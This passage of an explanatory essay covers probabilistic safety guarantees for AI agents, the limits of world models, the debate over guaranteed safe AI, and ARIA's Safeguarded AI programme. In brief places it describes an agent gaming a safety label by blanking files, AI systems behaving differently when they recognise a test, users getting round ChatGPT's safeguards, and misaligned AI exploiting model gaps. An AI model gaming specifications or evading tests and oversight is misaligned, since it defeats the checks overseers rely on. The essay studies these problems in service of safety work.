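The operator who draws up the agent's table may not know that the agent behaves differently when its network connection drops. Suppose the connection drops on 1% of working steps, and the agent then either does something unsafe or goes back to work, with equal probability. If that 1% is subtracted from the probability of staying in W, the probability of ever reaching U rises from 0.046 to 0.054, and the agent no longer meets its limit of 0.05. The connection drops in only about 1.7% of runs, so the probability that it never drops in 50 test runs is 0.43.

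A wide enough interval can cover a missing state. The range of 0.01 to 0.04 used earlier for the step from W to U is wide enough here, because dropped connections add only 0.005 to that probability. If the connection dropped on a tenth of working steps, the drops would add 0.05, and the range would be too narrow.

Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it can steer a system towards the parts of the model that are wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learned its model of a warehouse mostly in the main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. The model also predicts a high reward for the shortcut, so the best policy in the model takes it. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, but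 proofs about real systems have had gaps too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### History that the state leaves out

The table gives the agent a 0.80 chance of passing any check. Suppose the agent passes the first check of a run with probability 0.913 but each later one with probability only 0.30, because a failed check usually means the task is hard. Over many runs it still passes 80% of its checks, so an operator who counts transitions gets the same table.

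The result of Bazille and colleagues implies that this table even gives the correct risk at the start of a run, 0.046. But the table is wrong about runs in progress. After a failed check, the agent's true risk is 0.114, while the table still gives 0.046. A monitor that uses the table and intervenes when the risk exceeds 0.1 would therefore do nothing after a failed check.

Adding the history to the state would correct this error, as with the clustered camera errors, but more data would not. Someone first has to suspect that earlier failures matter and compare the pass rates.

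### Conditions that change and environments that adapt

An accurate model can become outdated. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such an inference may stop being valid if human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

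For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in front of a self-driving car once every 100 miles, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. The self-driving car then has one collision per million miles on average. If drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in five times as often, it will have five collisions per million miles, although its own behaviour has not changed.

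Opponents can adapt quickly. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Even a stochastic game covers only the attacks included in its model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to create new situations, so they advise designers to assume that conditions will change.

### Formulas that miss what their authors meant

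The example of the waiting agent showed that a formula can leave out part of what its author wants. A formula can also depend on a label that does not mean what it seems to. Suppose a program labels a state `unsafe` whenever the agent deletes a file without permission. If the agent overwrites the file with blanks instead, the program does not apply the label, although the damage is the same.

As long as the agent rarely blanks files, the label is a good measure of harm. But if a designer searches for the policy most likely to finish without reaching a state labelled `unsafe`, the search may select one that blanks files, because it scores better than one that deletes them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be very accurate if a system is good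 at optimising for it.

They also suggest that requirements on a whole system can be easier to state than requirements on its parts. For example, it is hard to define formally what it means for a vehicle's neural network to recognise every pedestrian correctly. It is easier to define a requirement that the vehicle keep a certain distance from people, although checking it in a model still requires assumptions about what the network detects.

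### Translating English into a formal language

Most people cannot write temporal logic, so a language model may have to translate their requirements. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from work with PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the initial situation and the goal, and a separate domain file defines the possible actions. An ordinary program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

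*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can write problem files that keep the meaning of an English description. Its dataset has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct files, about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, such as which block is on which. Others summarise, for instance by asking for all the blocks in a single tower.

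Two different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text is not enough. Zuo and colleagues' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts the file leaves implicit, and checks whether the two graphs match, ignoring the objects' names.

Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without further training, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For example, if someone asks for the red block on top of the blue one and the file puts the blue one on top, the planner will find a valid plan for building the wrong tower. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task, described the right problem in 34.2% of its files.

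These results somewhat overstate how often the models misunderstood the English. Many errors came from models adding object types, which are common in other PDDL files but do not exist in two of the three domains tested. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored such errors.

In a follow-up paper, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave the language model up to two chances to correct its file. They accepted a file if it had valid syntax, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and passed a second language model's check against the description. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini on two collections of problems.

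| Collection | Worked example in the prompt | Accepted | Same meaning as the correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Planetarium | yes | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench | no | 77.2% | 84.2% |
| AutoPlanBench | yes | 75.0% | 71.4% |

The AutoPlanBench descriptions are probably easier because a program generated them from the correct files, almost fact by fact. In the Planetarium runs with a worked example, about a third of the accepted files still described the wrong problem.

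The second language model was a poor judge. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13, about what chance would produce. Nine of the 12 files it accepted were faithful to the description, but so were eight of the 12 it rejected. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which often produced acceptable files but matched the correct ones less consistently.

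Neither study tested temporal logic. A planning goal of this kind describes only a final situation, while a temporal-logic formula can also specify the order of events, a deadline and which runs a probability applies to. The earlier requirement of "90% reliability" had two reasonable translations, so even a fluent translator would have had to ask which one the author meant.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

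Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make all these assumptions explicit. In what they call guaranteed safe AI, a system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it does not.

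Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. Testers may miss a serious flaw, especially one that an attacker has hidden, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. Other fields of engineering moved beyond trial and error long ago. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think that AI systems in equally critical roles should meet standards at least as strict.

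They rate possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives examples, with their levels in brackets.

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none, with assumptions implicit in the training data (0) | causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics (4) |
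| Specification | the intuitions of human judges (1) | hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | everything that people might want in any context (7) |
| Verifier | ad hoc tests (1) | a search that would eventually cover every input (6) | a proven upper bound on the probability of failure (9) |

Exact calculation and supermartingale certificates can already provide a level-9 verifier for suitable models. They do not supply the model or the specification.

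Parts of the world that are too complicated to predict need a conservative over-approximation, meaning a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur. The model can treat people's behaviour as an open choice, as an MDP does with an unknown environment. For example, suppose a household robot can stop within half a second and nobody in the house moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the robot starts braking whenever someone comes within 1 metre plus its stopping distance, it will be stationary before they touch. Proving this doesn't require knowing what people want or where they are going.

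But the more behaviours a model allows, the less one can prove about it. If the same robot had to allow for people moving at 10 metres per second, it would have to stay 5 metres plus its stopping distance away from them, which is impossible in most rooms. The limit used in an over-approximation must therefore be both true and tight enough to prove something useful.

### The critics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has ever produced one for an engineered system in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing system's design for internal errors, but the tool could not show that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions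 have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

The threats that worry people most are among the hardest to model, because they involve human bodies, minds and societies. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need data about its starting conditions. Researchers have mapped about a millionth of a human brain in detail, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will close these gaps in time, because an AI system that could close them might already be dangerous.

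Opponents make small gaps more serious. If a model is wrong in one situation in a million and situations arise by chance, the error may hardly matter. But an attacker or a misaligned AI system that can search for that situation may bring it about every time. Dalrymple and colleagues cite opponents as a reason that tests are inadequate, and the same reasoning applies to their world models.

Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer and to remove errors from software, but he would find the claims about them more reasonable if their authors promised estimates instead of guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much. Some of Dickson's criticism applies mainly to a paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, which describes mathematical proof as the only hope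 for a guaranteed way to control very capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues include bounds on probabilities among their guarantees, so those guarantees do not always require zero risk.

### Replies to the critics

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to think that testing relies on assumptions too, but it does not show that anyone can write down assumptions that are both true and strong enough for a proof.

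Their other general reply is that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. But an AI system's predictions might be accurate without being in a form people could audit. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might follow, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

A narrower requirement can avoid some of the difficulty. Nobody can currently prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, but one could prove that its control program rejects every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. That proof needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Designers can also make systems easier to verify, for instance by replacing a neural network with an ordinary program.

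Experts can audit a world model if they can inspect its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, which experts would check against established science. An audit can catch an implausible assumption, but it would probably miss the dropped connection in the agent's table if none of the auditors knew about it.

A verifier can also require the specification to hold in every model that fits the data, as with an interval MDP. Delgrange describes a learning method that changes a policy only if the new one is better in all such models. The method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to large systems. Its guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the models considered.

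Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose a policy always meets a requirement in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the policy then meets the requirement in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has an error probability of ε = 0.001, the probability of no error is 0.99 over ten steps but only 0.37 over a thousand. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 over a thousand steps requires an ε of about 0.00005. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is that low takes nearly 60,000 observed steps without an error, and the result applies later only if conditions stay the same.

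Monitoring can help when conditions change. For example, a vehicle whose proof is valid only in dry weather might have a rain sensor and a simple backup controller that pulls over when rain starts. The proof then has to cover the switch to the backup as well as normal driving. This works if the sensor detects the change early enough and a safe backup exists. An aircraft cannot stop in the air the way a car can usually stop at the roadside. A rain sensor also does not help with hazards that nobody expected.

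Dickson also asks how a user can know that the machine they are using matches the one in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering and responds to it by erasing its secret keys. Such hardware does not exist as a general solution, and ARIA, the UK agency that funds work on the proposal, still considers the problem open.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59m programme, which Dalrymple founded, offers the largest test of these ideas described here. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to check other AI agents. ARIA compared the intended guarantees with those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme had three parts:

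- tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs;
- machine learning, with £18m for a team that would train AI systems to use those tools;
- applications in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

The applications were meant to show that AI could control cyber-physical systems (those in which software interacts with physical processes) with proven limits on the probability of harm. The earlier formula that compares harm with doing nothing comes from this original plan.

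In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive without special funding. He also said ARIA would "more likely than not" have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18m to the tools.

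ARIA then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus of that part of the programme, again citing the pace of AI progress. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA now considers false. It wanted to concentrate on the most urgent need. The projects from the first call continue, including one whose researchers interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

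In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis for the programme. It has two parts: open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formal proofs, and applications, starting with cybersecurity. Another reason for the change, according to Ammann, is that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

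Probabilistic guarantees are still part of the plan. The thesis includes probabilistic temporal logic, comparisons with doing nothing, and supermartingale certificates. The theory projects Dalrymple originally selected still connect the programme with research described earlier. Calinescu leads the work on ULTIMATE, and Abate and Giacobbe lead projects on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates. Energy, transport and medical devices remain possible applications once the tools are more mature.

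ARIA has since awarded £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It had some reason for optimism, because formally verified software had withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Such proofs have required a great deal of human work, which AI may now reduce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

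In such a proof, the program replaces the world model, which removes much of the uncertainty about physical and human behaviour. The hardware and the specification can still cause problems. The theorem about zlib, for example, covers only files that the compressor produced, so protection against a malformed file from an attacker requires a separate property.

ARIA's change of direction does not show that probabilistic guarantees for cyber-physical systems are impossible. ARIA reports no failed attempt to prove one and does not give infeasibility as a reason for the change. However, it is explaining its own funding decisions, so its account is not independent. Dalrymple's remark that ARIA would probably have selected no machine-learning team is weak evidence either way, because he linked it to the falling value of a specialised team and did not discuss the quality of the proposals.

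The programme has not shown that such guarantees are feasible either. ARIA cancelled the programme's second call for applications, which could have provided a more direct test. The move to software, where models can be far more accurate, fits Dickson's prediction about where formal methods will be useful, although ARIA does not give that as a reason. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another call before then.
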